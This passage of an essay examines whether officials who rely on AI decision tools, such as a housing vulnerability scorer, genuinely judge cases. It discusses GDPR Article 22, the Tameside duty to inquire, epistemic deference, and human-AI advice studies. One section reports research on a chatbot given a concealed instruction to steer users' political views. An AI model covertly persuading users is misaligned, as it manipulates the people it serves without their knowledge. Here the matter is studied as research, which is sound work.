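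If the refusal fails this test, Article 22C gives the applicant a right to information about the decision, and the council must let him make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Because his file concerns his health, Article 22B also prohibits a solely automated decision, with limited exceptions. It therefore matters a good deal to the council whether its officer did more than sign. The officer who spent ten minutes checking the letter for typing errors was certainly involved, but a court could hardly call that involvement meaningful, because the officer was not reviewing the decision.

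Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it supplied a number and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people in her position would lack protection, because the agency would claim that it had decided nothing and the lender would be unable to explain the score.

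The SCHUFA ruling places the decision before anyone at the bank has opened the file. Applied to the housing case, it would place the decision at the moment the tool returned "not vulnerable", provided the officers nearly always follow the tool. That fits Stader's observation that a calculation contains judgments somebody made beforehand. But the Court of Justice needed to know how much the people at the end of the process relied on the score, because job titles could not show where the decision was made. The ruling does not bind English courts, although they may take it into account.

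California's privacy regulations contain the most detailed of these tests. A business counts as having human involvement only if the human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the system's output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions.

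If these conditions applied to the housing officer, they would often give the same answer as the endorsement view, but not always.

| Officer | Human involvement under California's test | Judged the case on the endorsement view |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the file, understands the score, can change the result | Yes | Yes, if the conclusion depended on the case |
| Signs unread | No | No |
| Reads and weighs everything, but a manager would force the refusal through | No | Yes |
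| Weighs the file carefully, but misunderstands what the score means | No | Yes, though perhaps badly |

The officer with the overbearing manager has considered the man's case and formed a view of it. The business still fails California's test, because a view that cannot affect the outcome gives the applicant no protection. The law rightly treats the decision as automated even though somebody has judged the case, so the legal category is different from the mental act of judging.

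### Responsibility where nobody judged

The institutional view is right about a good deal. Only somebody with the power to decide can bind the council, and the council cannot escape a decision by proving that its officer wasn't paying attention. The applicant also needs to know whom to hold to account, and he can learn this from the law without a theory of the mind.

But the law can assign responsibility to people who judged nothing. On Kerr's approach, the Deputy Commissioner would have had to accept a waiver that neither he nor anyone else had considered. Judge Wingate's court had to answer for a draft that had not been through its checks. The law does this deliberately, since an institution that answered only for what its staff had thought about would have a reason to stop them thinking. So finding out who is responsible for the refusal doesn't establish whether anyone judged the applicant,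 or who did.

Even in the legal sense of "judged", holding the office is not enough, so it doesn't help a defender to reply that I have brought in another sense of the word and that only the legal one matters in public life. The Australian majority looked for a mental process, the Quebec judge looked for an arbitrator who had reviewed the result, and in Opperman the test was a considered view. Under California's regulations, it matters whether the reviewer analysed the output. To apply any of these tests, a lawyer has to find out what the person knew and did, just as a philosopher of endorsement would. Under English homelessness law, a council is also expected to make inquiries before it decides, so even an officer who sincerely considered the file may have done too little.

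Hart's scorer also has both authority and a duty. Suppose a scorer spends the match in the bar and then writes down whatever an app displays. The score stands unless somebody overturns it, because the scorer had the authority to settle it. But people would still complain that nobody had been watching the game, and their complaint would rest on the rules of the office.

A more determined defender might point out, correctly, that officials' thoughts matter in law only because lawmakers chose to make them matter, and that lawmakers could choose otherwise. Under Article 22D of the UK GDPR, a minister can make regulations specifying cases in which there is "to be taken to be" meaningful human involvement, or in which there isn't. Lawyers use this kind of phrase to treat something as true whether or not it is. A minister could use the power to recognise good practice, for instance by describing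 a kind of review that has proved effective. But the same power could cover a housing office where officers sign forty refusals in an afternoon, which would change the council's legal position without changing how the officers work.

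## Awareness: what the person must know

Most legal tests of human involvement depend on what the official knew, but a housing officer can be unaware of four different things.

The officer may not know that there is a judgment to make. If the software shows "not vulnerable" above a button marked "confirm", an officer might press it believing that a colleague had already decided, much as the official in *Pintarich* did not know that his letter appeared to waive the interest. An officer who knows there is a question may not know the facts of the case, such as how often the applicant has been in hospital. The officer may also not know that an AI output is shaping their view, because AI-generated summaries and list orders aren't always labelled. Even an officer who knows what part the tool plays may not know how it fails.

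A person can have any of this knowledge without the rest. For example, the manager who bought the tool may know its error rates but nothing about the applicant.

### What each view requires

| Must the officer know... | Committed judge | Accuracy | Endorsement | Law and institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| that there is a question to judge? | Yes | No | Yes | Usually |
| the facts of the case? | Yes, at least in outline | Only if it improves accuracy | Enough for the conclusion to depend on them | Yes, after reasonable inquiry |
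| that an AI output is shaping their view? | Yes, on Smith's strict advice | Only if it improves accuracy | Not to judge, but often to judge well | Depends on the rules |
| how the tool can fail? | Yes, on Smith's strict advice | No, but somebody must | Not to judge, but often to judge well | Partly in California, unsettled in England |

Smith's strict advice is to use only reckoning systems one can fully answer for. Following it requires the officer to know about the tool as well as the man, because nobody can answer for an influence they don't know about. If the officer only has to care whether the finding is true, judging doesn't require knowing about the tool, though an officer who cared would presumably want to know.

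On the accuracy view, an officer who knows nothing can still pass on excellent findings. But no one can justifiably call the findings excellent unless someone knows the tool's error rate.

The endorsement view requires the officer to know what the question about this applicant is. It does not require the officer to think "I am now judging" or to know where all of their beliefs came from, since nobody could know that.

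None of the views clearly requires a judge to be conscious. Awareness here means knowledge, and people keep their knowledge when they are asleep. The accuracy view plainly does not require consciousness. Courts ask what an official considered, but they work this out from documents and have no test for what considering felt like. A system without experiences might also satisfy the endorsement view, if Grzankowski and colleagues are right that it could have beliefs. The committed-judge view comes closest to requiring consciousness, since it is hard to see how anything could be at stake for a being that experienced nothing. Smith left this unclear, however.

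### The duty to inquire

English law's rule about what officials must find out predates their use of AI and comes from a dispute about schools in Tameside, in the north of England. The council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensive schools, which don't. In May 1976 the opposition won control of the council and decided to keep the grammar schools. This meant choosing pupils for 240 places before September, and teachers had threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State for Education could intervene if he was "satisfied" that a council was acting unreasonably, and he ordered Tameside to carry out the old plan.

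In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976), the House of Lords ruled for the council. Lord Wilberforce accepted that a power worded in this way might exclude the courts from matters of "pure judgment". But he said that where a judgment depends on facts, a court must ask whether those facts exist and whether the minister took them into account, though only the minister may weigh them. In a housing case, a court can therefore ask whether the officer found out how ill the applicant is, but it should leave the officer to decide how ill an applicant has to be.

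Huq explains that another of the judges, Lord Diplock, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without their help.

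Later courts have interpreted the duty narrowly. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that the choice of what inquiries to make is mainly up to the public authority. Under what lawyers call the *Wednesbury* standard, a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. So the housing officer who skips a sensible telephone call to the doctor breaks the law only if the missing information is so central that the decision is irrational without it.

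*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) suggests that an official who relies too heavily on an automated prompt could breach this duty by failing to learn the relevant facts. That would cover an officer who signed without opening the file, but it may not cover one who read every page and knew nothing about the tool.

### Inquiring into the tool

Huq argues that when an AI system materially influences a decision, the duty extends to the system itself. He thinks the authority should ask whether the system is suitable, including whether its output answers the legal question at all. The authority should also ask how reliable the system is, including which errors it makes, how often, and for which groups.

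One accuracy figure isn't enough to answer those questions. Suppose a council tests its tool on 1,000 past applicants, 200 of whom a careful panel judged vulnerable. The tool gets 900 right, so the supplier can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. But in 80 of its 100 mistakes, the tool labelled a vulnerable person "not vulnerable", and most of those 80 people had a mental illness.

| Applicants | Number | Labelled "not vulnerable" | Wrongly labelled "not vulnerable" |
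|---|---|---|---|
| Report a mental illness | 300 | 260 | 65 (25%) |
| Everyone else | 700 | 600 | 15 (2.5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 860 | 80 (9%) |

The applicant in the housing case reports depression. The label is wrong one time in four for people who report depression and one time in forty for everyone else. An officer who knew only the overall error rate would have no reason to read his file more carefully than any other.

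Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, similarly proposes that courts examine whether the human decision-maker considered how accurately the system performs in live use, whether its inputs have a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, and how much weight to give factors outside the algorithm. But officers see one file at a time and seldom learn what happened afterwards, so they cannot measure live accuracy on their own. The council has to test the system and give officers results they can use.

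Some public bodies may have no information to pass on. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) found no adequate assessment of how the tools UK officials use in asylum cases affect the quality of decisions, or of how far the tools discriminate. The *Tameside* duty to inquire might help here too. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* treats it as a possible way to challenge public bodies that fail to collect systemic information.

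In the 2025 edition of his textbook *Administrative Law*, which Huq discusses, the legal scholar Paul Craig argues that the law should require authorities to inquire further where AI contributes significantly to a decision. He doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is enough, and suggests that courts review decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can already require further inquiry. What an authority needs to know to decide rationally depends on the circumstances, so if it relies heavily on a recommendation, information about the system's reliability may become central. The authority then has to inquire further, although the threshold for a court to intervene stays the same.

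Huq's reply is convincing for a council that asked its supplier nothing. The two positions differ more when a council asked a little, for instance if it obtained the 90% figure and stopped there. Under *Wednesbury* the applicant must show that no reasonable council would have stopped there, whereas under a more searching review the judges could decide for themselves whether the council had asked enough. Craig's approach would protect this applicant better, but it would make judges second-guess technical testing. Courts may already be moving towards his approach where liberty is at stake. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, describes a recent case suggesting that the Home Secretary's duty to inquire before detaining some migrants is more demanding than lawyers had thought.

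Telling officers about a tool's faults can also lead them to trust it too much. Kazim and Tomlinson describe an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, whose participants trusted an automated aid at first, then distrusted even a reliable one after seeing it make errors. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, participants trusted it and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. An officer who hears that the tool "sometimes struggles with mental illness" may feel that the problem is under control.

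### Experiments with a Mars landing

Knowing the case might protect people from a tool's mistakes even if they know little about the tool. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested this with a game in which participants commanded a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe or abort. They looked at six charts of a proposed landing path, gave an answer, saw what an "AI Mission Computer" recommended, and then gave a final answer. The researchers had fixed the computer's recommendations in advance.

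Some participants saw only the charts. Others first saw the landing conditions: satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry. Another group saw the same screens and had to answer a question about each. Everyone played ten rounds.

In the first experiment, with 90 people, the computer's recommendation was always right. Before seeing it, people who had only the charts reached the same answer in roughly 60% to 85% of rounds, compared with 80% to 95% for those who knew the conditions. After seeing it, both groups reached that answer in about 90% of rounds. People with a perfect adviser evidently didn't need much knowledge of the case, as the accuracy view would predict.

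In the second experiment, with another 90 people, the researchers made the computer wrong in 40% of rounds, always in particular weather, and did not warn anyone about those conditions. People who knew more about the conditions agreed with its wrong advice less often, a statistically significant difference. But their agreement fell only towards 40%, and the ideal was zero. The information had no significant effect on final agreement across all rounds or on how much people said they trusted the computer. It also made the task more demanding.

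The journal version, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, states in its abstract that participants could "pinpoint" the limits of the computer's abilities. That seems generous, since even the best-informed participants wrongly sided with it about two times in five.

In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, Srivastava and Feigh (2024) then compared information about the conditions with explanations of the computer's advice. They used data from 180 people, including some from the earlier experiments. All of them had the computer that was right 60% of the time, so anyone who always followed its advice would have scored 60%. People who received neither the information nor an explanation made the correct final decision in about 70% of rounds, while those who received the information, a one-sentence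 explanation, or both were correct in about 80%.

The explanations improved accuracy about as much as the information did, but people who had only an explanation changed their answers to match the computer's slightly more often. This isn't surprising, because the explanation always supported the computer's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

These results support giving the officer the file as well as the label, but mistakes were easier to catch in the game than they would be in a housing office. The computer failed in certain weather, and the extra screens showed the weather, so participants had the facts that could reveal a mistake. The doctor's letter would help the officer in the same way if the tool ignored doctors' letters. It would help much less if the tool went wrong because the council's old records contained few people with depression, since the officer couldn't learn that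 from this man's file.

### Persuasion without the person's knowledge

People can't allow for an influence they don't know about, so hidden influence seems especially dangerous to judgment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured the effect of one kind. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks they divided 3,160 of them at random. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a concealed instruction to argue briefly against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, but at most once per conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot over the same period, and 632 of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that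 openly argued against their view.

The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the hidden persuasion, which moved it by 0.034. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted answers by about 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion shifted them by about 1 point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

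One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had talked with the chatbot about basic income. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics for everyone, which raised the share to 60% by the end. But rarity wasn't the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on people who encountered the argument because of the instruction was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose conversations offered more openings for it were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is probably a weak way to persuade people.

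This is reassuring about chatbots that slip politics into ordinary conversations, but much less so about the housing tool, which addresses on every file the exact question the officer has to answer.

The experiment also gives no evidence that awareness protects people. Participants could tell that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them, yet it persuaded them far more than the hidden persuasion did. The open conversation was also longer, more focused and more recent, so the experiment can't show how much difference the openness made. The hidden persuasion wasn't completely hidden either. Everyone had agreed to join a study in which they might encounter persuasive information, and people in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely than the control group to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

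A voter who changes her mind about basic income may still have used her own judgment. She may have heard a good argument, thought about it and accepted it. A person influenced without an argument has nothing to weigh, but this voter could read the chatbot's argument and reject it, even though the chatbot's instructions concealed why it raised the subject.

### The file that the tool ranked first

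Suppose the tool scores forty applications overnight and lists them by how likely each applicant is to be vulnerable, with the most likely first. The man's application is thirty-fourth. The screen shows no recommendation, and nobody has told the officers that the list is ranked. The housing officer does everything else right. The officer knows that vulnerability is a matter for judgment, reads the whole file, telephones the doctor, has enough time and authority, and applies the correct legal test. The officer then concludes that the man is not vulnerable and signs.

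Public bodies already sort cases in this way. According to Counsel magazine, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions has a model that scores requests for advance benefit payments by fraud risk and flags high-scoring requests for staff to review. Sales mentions a Home Office tool that gave visa applications risk ratings, which significantly affected the outcomes.

The order of the files could affect the officer's judgment without giving the officer a reason for it. After thirty-three people who mostly seemed worse off, this man's depression may look mild. On the endorsement view, the officer has still judged his case if a letter reporting a suicide attempt would have changed the officer's mind, since every judgment has some causes that the judge doesn't know about. But if the officer would have found the same man vulnerable had his file come third, the judgment doesn't deserve much trust.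 The council could check for this effect by shuffling the files for a few months and comparing the results.

A council might reasonably hide the scores from the officer, because nobody can defer to a score they have never seen. It should then shuffle the files as well, because a list sorted by score would still influence the officer.

The law would have more reason to blame the council than the officer, who could hardly ask about the reliability of a system that nobody had mentioned. If the ranking materially influenced the refusal, Huq's argument implies that the council should have asked, and the officer's careful reading doesn't make up for that failure. The officer did judge the applicant, but had no chance to correct for the ranking. An officer who cared whether the finding was true would, on learning about the ranking, want to reread the applicant's file first thing in the morning,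 before any of the others.

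## Method: weighing the recommendation or deferring to it

An officer who has read the file and knows the tool's record still has to decide how to use the tool's answer. Suppose the doctor's letter inclines the officer towards "vulnerable", but the tool, which is right more often than the officer, returns "not vulnerable". The officer could defer, setting the letter aside and adopting the tool's answer because the tool is usually right, or could weigh the answer as one more piece of evidence. Philosophers argued about this choice for human experts before they turned to AI. It matters here because an officer who defers may reach a sensible belief without judging the applicant's case.

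### Replacing one's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that a legitimate authority's instruction replaces people's own judgment about what to do and isn't just one more consideration. He thought authority was justified to the extent that people act on the right reasons more often by following it than by deciding for themselves. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from action to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. Baril's review, also called *Epistemic Authority*, quotes her pre-emption thesis that an authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons" and "is not simply added to them". Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so a housing tool could be one too.

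The usual argument for pre-emption is based on track records. On yes-or-no questions, a source that is right more often than the officer overall must also be right more often when the two disagree. An officer who overrules it will therefore lose accuracy on average, unless there is some way to identify the cases where the officer is right. Research comparing experts with formulas suggests that experts are poor at identifying those cases.

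In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann explains how one reason can cancel others without outweighing them. In one example, Fred sees widgets that look red, and then a colleague tells him that a red light is shining on them. Fred can no longer use their appearance as evidence that they are red, though the colleague's remark is no evidence that they are some other colour. Grundmann thinks an expert's judgment cancels a layperson's reasons in the same way, because the expert has normally considered the same evidence and is better at reasoning about it.

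The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that pre-emption leaves people unable to reject outrageous advice, such as a doctor's instruction to take 4,000 pills an hour. Grundmann replies that experts cancel only reasons in their own domain. A patient needs no medical training to see that nobody could swallow that many pills. But he accepts that laypeople must sometimes believe an expert who seems obviously wrong, like a logic student whose instructor says that an apparently hopeless argument is valid.

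Grundmann also ties expertise to particular methods. An astrophysicist is better than other people at predicting when a comet will return, but no better at seeing it in the sky. Likewise, the tool may estimate risk from records better than the officer does, but those records may not include what the doctor said on the phone this morning. Grundmann's reason for pre-emption doesn't apply to evidence the tool never received, so even an officer who accepts pre-emption needs to know what evidence the tool had.

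Baril's reservation is a different one, that working out one's own moral and religious beliefs may be an important part of living well. This could apply to the officer, since the vulnerability finding is partly a moral question. But a correct finding matters more to the applicant than the officer's intellectual independence does.

### Keeping one's own reasons

Christoph Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that pre-emption gives especially bad results when a person and an authority already agree. An officer with good reasons for thinking the man is not vulnerable would have to give up those reasons on learning that the tool's assessment was the same. Lackey concludes in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* that people should not adopt a general policy of either adding an authority's reasons to their own or replacing their own reasons with the authority's.

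Lange (2025) thinks, in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, that pre-emption is riskier with AI than with human experts. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered whatever they know. They can often tell when a human expert is confused or biased, but Lange thinks AI systems show fewer signs of failure. A doctor who drops her own reasons in favour of an unexplained output also has no other reasons to replace them. These worries apply more to a predictive score than to a current language model, which can express doubt and give reasons, though it may give them just as fluently when it is wrong.

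Lange defends a total evidence view, on which an AI output adds to the user's reasons and does not replace them. He turns this into a rule. The user should defer to a system with a proven advantage unless one of these conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
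- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

He claims the view has three advantages. Experts keep their skills because they have to stay involved. The view justifies human oversight without relying on moral or political values, since somebody has to watch for the four conditions. It also explains why it can be rational to distrust a system that hasn't been shown to be reliable.

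The case for oversight is the most convincing of these. The claim about skill is partly a prediction, and an officer who has found nothing wrong in a hundred files may stop looking. Defenders of pre-emption can also explain justified distrust, because they ask people to defer to a source only if those people have reason to recognise it as an authority.

A more awkward problem is that Lange's rule still ends in deference. In an ordinary case, his officer adopts the tool's answer just as Zagzebski's would. But Lange's officer reads the file first, because there is no other way to find out whether it contains something the tool missed. That officer would therefore have reached a different conclusion if the doctor's letter had contained decisive news that the tool could not read. On the endorsement view, this officer has judged the case, whereas one who relies on the tool's record alone has judged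 only the tool. Grundmann can accept this, because he says he is not using "judgment" to mean something a person does.

### What weighing changes

Suppose that half of all applicants are vulnerable, and that the tool is right 90% of the time and the officer 75%. Suppose too that each is equally accurate for vulnerable and non-vulnerable applicants, and that they make mistakes independently. The odds of being right are then 9:1 for the tool and 3:1 for the officer. When they disagree, the odds favour the tool by 9 to 3, so its answer is 75% likely to be correct. When they agree, the odds multiply to 27:1, so their shared answer is about 96% likely to be correct.

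Out of 1,000 applicants, the officer and the tool will disagree about 300, and the tool will be right about 225 of those. An officer who weighs the evidence perfectly will therefore side with the tool every time, as an officer who defers does, and both will be right in 900 cases. But the deferring officer is 90% sure of every answer, while the weighing officer is 96% sure of 700 answers and 75% sure of the other 300.

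Confidence can affect what the council should do even when it doesn't change which answer is more likely. If a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful acceptance, the council should accept anyone whose chance of being vulnerable is above one in six, or about 17%. When the tool returns "not vulnerable", the deferring officer puts the chance that the man is vulnerable at 10% and refuses him. The weighing officer who had thought him vulnerable puts it at 25% and accepts him. This is a better argument for weighing than accuracy, which weighing doesn't improve in this example.

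The officer needs opposing evidence with odds better than 9:1 to conclude that the tool is probably wrong. Suppose the doctor rings with news of a kind that correctly indicates vulnerability 95% of the time. Its odds of 19:1 outweigh the tool's 9:1, so the man is now about 68% likely to be vulnerable.

The officer may also learn that the tool is weaker on cases like this one. In the council's imaginary test, the tool's "not vulnerable" label was wrong for one in four applicants who reported a mental illness, so the odds that the label is right fall to 3:1. If an officer with the usual 75% accuracy disagrees about such an applicant, the odds become even. Lange's conditions affect the odds in these two ways. Problems with the system lower the odds that its answer is right, and new evidence or another good source raises the odds against it.

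### Evidence that both have already used

The calculation assumed that the officer and the tool make independent mistakes. That is unlikely if both rely on the same doctor's letter, because a misleading letter would mislead both. In the table, their accuracy stays at 75% and 90%, but they share more of their mistakes.

| Out of 1,000 applicants | Independent mistakes | Many shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
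| Both right | 675 | 725 |
| Only the tool right | 225 | 175 |
| Only the officer right | 75 | 25 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 75 |
| Chance the tool is right when they agree | 96% | 91% |
| Chance the tool is right when they disagree | 75% | 88% |

When the officer and the tool tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is barely more reliable than the tool's usual 90%. An officer who wrongly assumes the mistakes are independent will be too confident after agreeing with the tool and will give too much weight to a disagreement.

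In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model the consequences of this error. They separate the value of the information the AI adds from the harm done when the person combines it badly with their own. If the AI and the person share little information, AI help improves decisions even when people wrongly assume independence. If they share a moderate amount, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, but a strong enough one improves them. If they share a lot, it is always better to let either the person or the AI decide alone. For someone who reasons perfectly, by contrast, extra information never makes decisions worse on average.

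### How well people weigh

Radiologists seem to make the mistake described in the model. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the combined opinion of five senior specialists. Even so, its predictions didn't improve the radiologists' average performance, whereas the clinical history did.

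The AI's predictions helped the radiologists when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen in the same X-ray. If they had only underweighted it, they would still have done better with the AI than without it. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it would usually be best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. The AI came from a 2019 project, and a stronger one would presumably strengthen the case for handing over whole decisions.

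Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied how people respond when they disagree with an AI. They analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten earlier datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. When the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, people kept their answer 80% of the time. Keeping their own answer was sometimes the better choice, but the AI was right in 77% of cases.

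An officer who responded to advice at these rates would do worse in the worked example than one who always deferred. If their mistakes are independent, the officer and the tool are both right in 67.5% of cases. The officer correctly resists the tool in another 6% (80% of 7.5%) and correctly switches in 7.65% (34% of 22.5%). The officer is therefore right in about 81% of cases, which is better than the 75% achieved alone but well short of the tool's 90%.

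This restores much of the force of the track-record argument. Total evidence better describes how an ideal reasoner would treat a recommendation, but the council employs people, and people told to weigh a recommendation may do it badly. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. Someone who cares only about accuracy would therefore question having clinicians weigh the recommendation instead of deferring to it.

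### What weight on advice measures

Researchers commonly measure reliance with a three-step design, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls the judge-advisor system. A person gives an initial answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. For numerical answers, the weight on advice is:

weight on advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose the officer first estimates the applicant's risk at 40%, sees the tool's estimate of 80%, and revises the estimate to 50%. The officer has moved 10 of the 40 points between the two estimates, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the officer kept the first estimate, and a weight of 1 means the officer adopted the tool's.

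The measured weight people give to advice depends partly on how researchers calculate it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people making forecasts gave an average weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI and 0.44 to advice from a human expert. These averages exclude rounds in which the advice was within five units of the initial forecast, since dividing by such a small gap can produce extreme values, and limit every weight to between 0 and 1. A calculation that gives more influence to rounds with larger gaps put both weights at 0.55.

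The number cannot distinguish judgment from compliance. One officer may move from 40 to 50 after rereading the letter and deciding that the tool is partly right. Another may move a quarter of the way towards every recommendation without reading anything. A third may privately stay at 40 and write 50 to please the manager. All three score 0.25. An officer who carefully rejects the tool's figure scores 0, as does one who never looked at it. When the officer and the tool start from the same figure, the formula divides by zero and gives no result, even though the applicant is worried about officers who agree without reading.

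Researchers can learn more by varying the quality of the advice and checking whether people give good advice more weight than bad advice. In *The Judgment Problem Behind AI*, Grawitch describes such a study, which he and his colleagues ran using a puzzle about surviving on the Moon. People who thought the AI was trustworthy tended to follow its recommendations whether they were good or bad. Those who rated their own expertise more highly followed them less, although their ratings were unrelated to how well they performed.

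Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measure in more detail how people revise their beliefs after AI advice. They showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that the person pictured was over 21. An AI then said "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer, which gave 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the advice. By the rules of probability, someone at 50% who gets advice from a source that is right 90% of the time should move 40 percentage points, while someone who is 99% sure of the opposite should move only about 7. Participants did roughly the reverse, moving furthest when the AI contradicted a view they were sure of and less when they were undecided.

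People barely revised their estimates when the AI confirmed a view they already held with some confidence. On average, they stopped revising upwards once they were about 62% sure that the person was over 21. That would make sense if they thought the AI had seen only what they had, but it could also mean that they treated agreement as a reason to stop thinking. The pattern appeared whether or not the researchers had told them how accurate the AI was.

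### Recommendation first, officer first, or no recommendation

A council can also ask the officer to give an answer before seeing the tool's, so that there is at least a record of what the officer thought without it.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders with 70 doctors, who worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors without AI scored 75%. Those who had the AI from the start scored 85%, and those who answered before consulting it scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, seeing the AI first gave a clear advantage of about 9 percentage points.

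The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. When it could see those answers, its own list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of the cases they checked, compared with 3% when it could not see them. An officer who gives a language model a provisional view and asks for a second opinion may likewise have their own view repeated to them.

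Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. This method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice, and it did at least as well in most comparisons where the AI also explained its answers. It did worse when the AI was wrong, and it needed a second person in a fifth to a half of cases. Berger and colleagues tested it by recombining answers from past experiments, not by running it in a workplace.

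In the worked example, this method is right 90% of the time, the same as deferring to the tool. But the first officer now reaches a conclusion about every applicant without knowing what the tool returned. If the officer has read the file properly, nobody can say that the tool did the judging. A council that could afford the extra officers would not have to choose between accuracy and human judgment here. Mistakes shared by the officer and the tool would still go unnoticed, however.

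In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) would drop the recommendation. He imagines two friends who help with hard decisions. Bluster always tells you which answer is right and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it. Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they would prefer, and only three chose Bluster. He thinks most AI advice resembles Bluster's, even when it comes with an explanation, because the explanation supports only the recommended answer.

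Miller calls the alternative hypothesis-driven support. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible conditions to three, and the doctor picks one to examine. The tool then lists the features that support that diagnosis, such as the lesion's colour and location, and those that count against it, such as its asymmetric shape. A housing tool could do the same for "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable", listing a doctor's diagnosis of the applicant as evidence for the first and the applicant's steady job as evidence for the second. Somebody still has to decide what counts as evidence, so the tool still influences the officer.

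In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to decide whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no AI, some received a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present, so they made a different mix of mistakes. Those who explored the evidence needed about as much of it as people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per set, compared with 28.9 for those who only received a recommendation.

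Benk and Miller call the lower standard a "hidden bias", but it isn't obviously worse, because people without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. The experiment does show that a recommendation can change how much evidence someone requires without changing their accuracy. In a housing office, the same number of mistakes could include more wrongful refusals, and a council that monitored only accuracy would miss the change. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) describes an earlier experiment which found that hypothesis-driven support improved decisions without taking longer, so the evidence on both speed and quality is mixed.

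Miller recommends this kind of support for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider. He admits that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too. His proposal makes judging easier, but it cannot make an officer with forty files read the evidence on both sides.

### A proof too long to read

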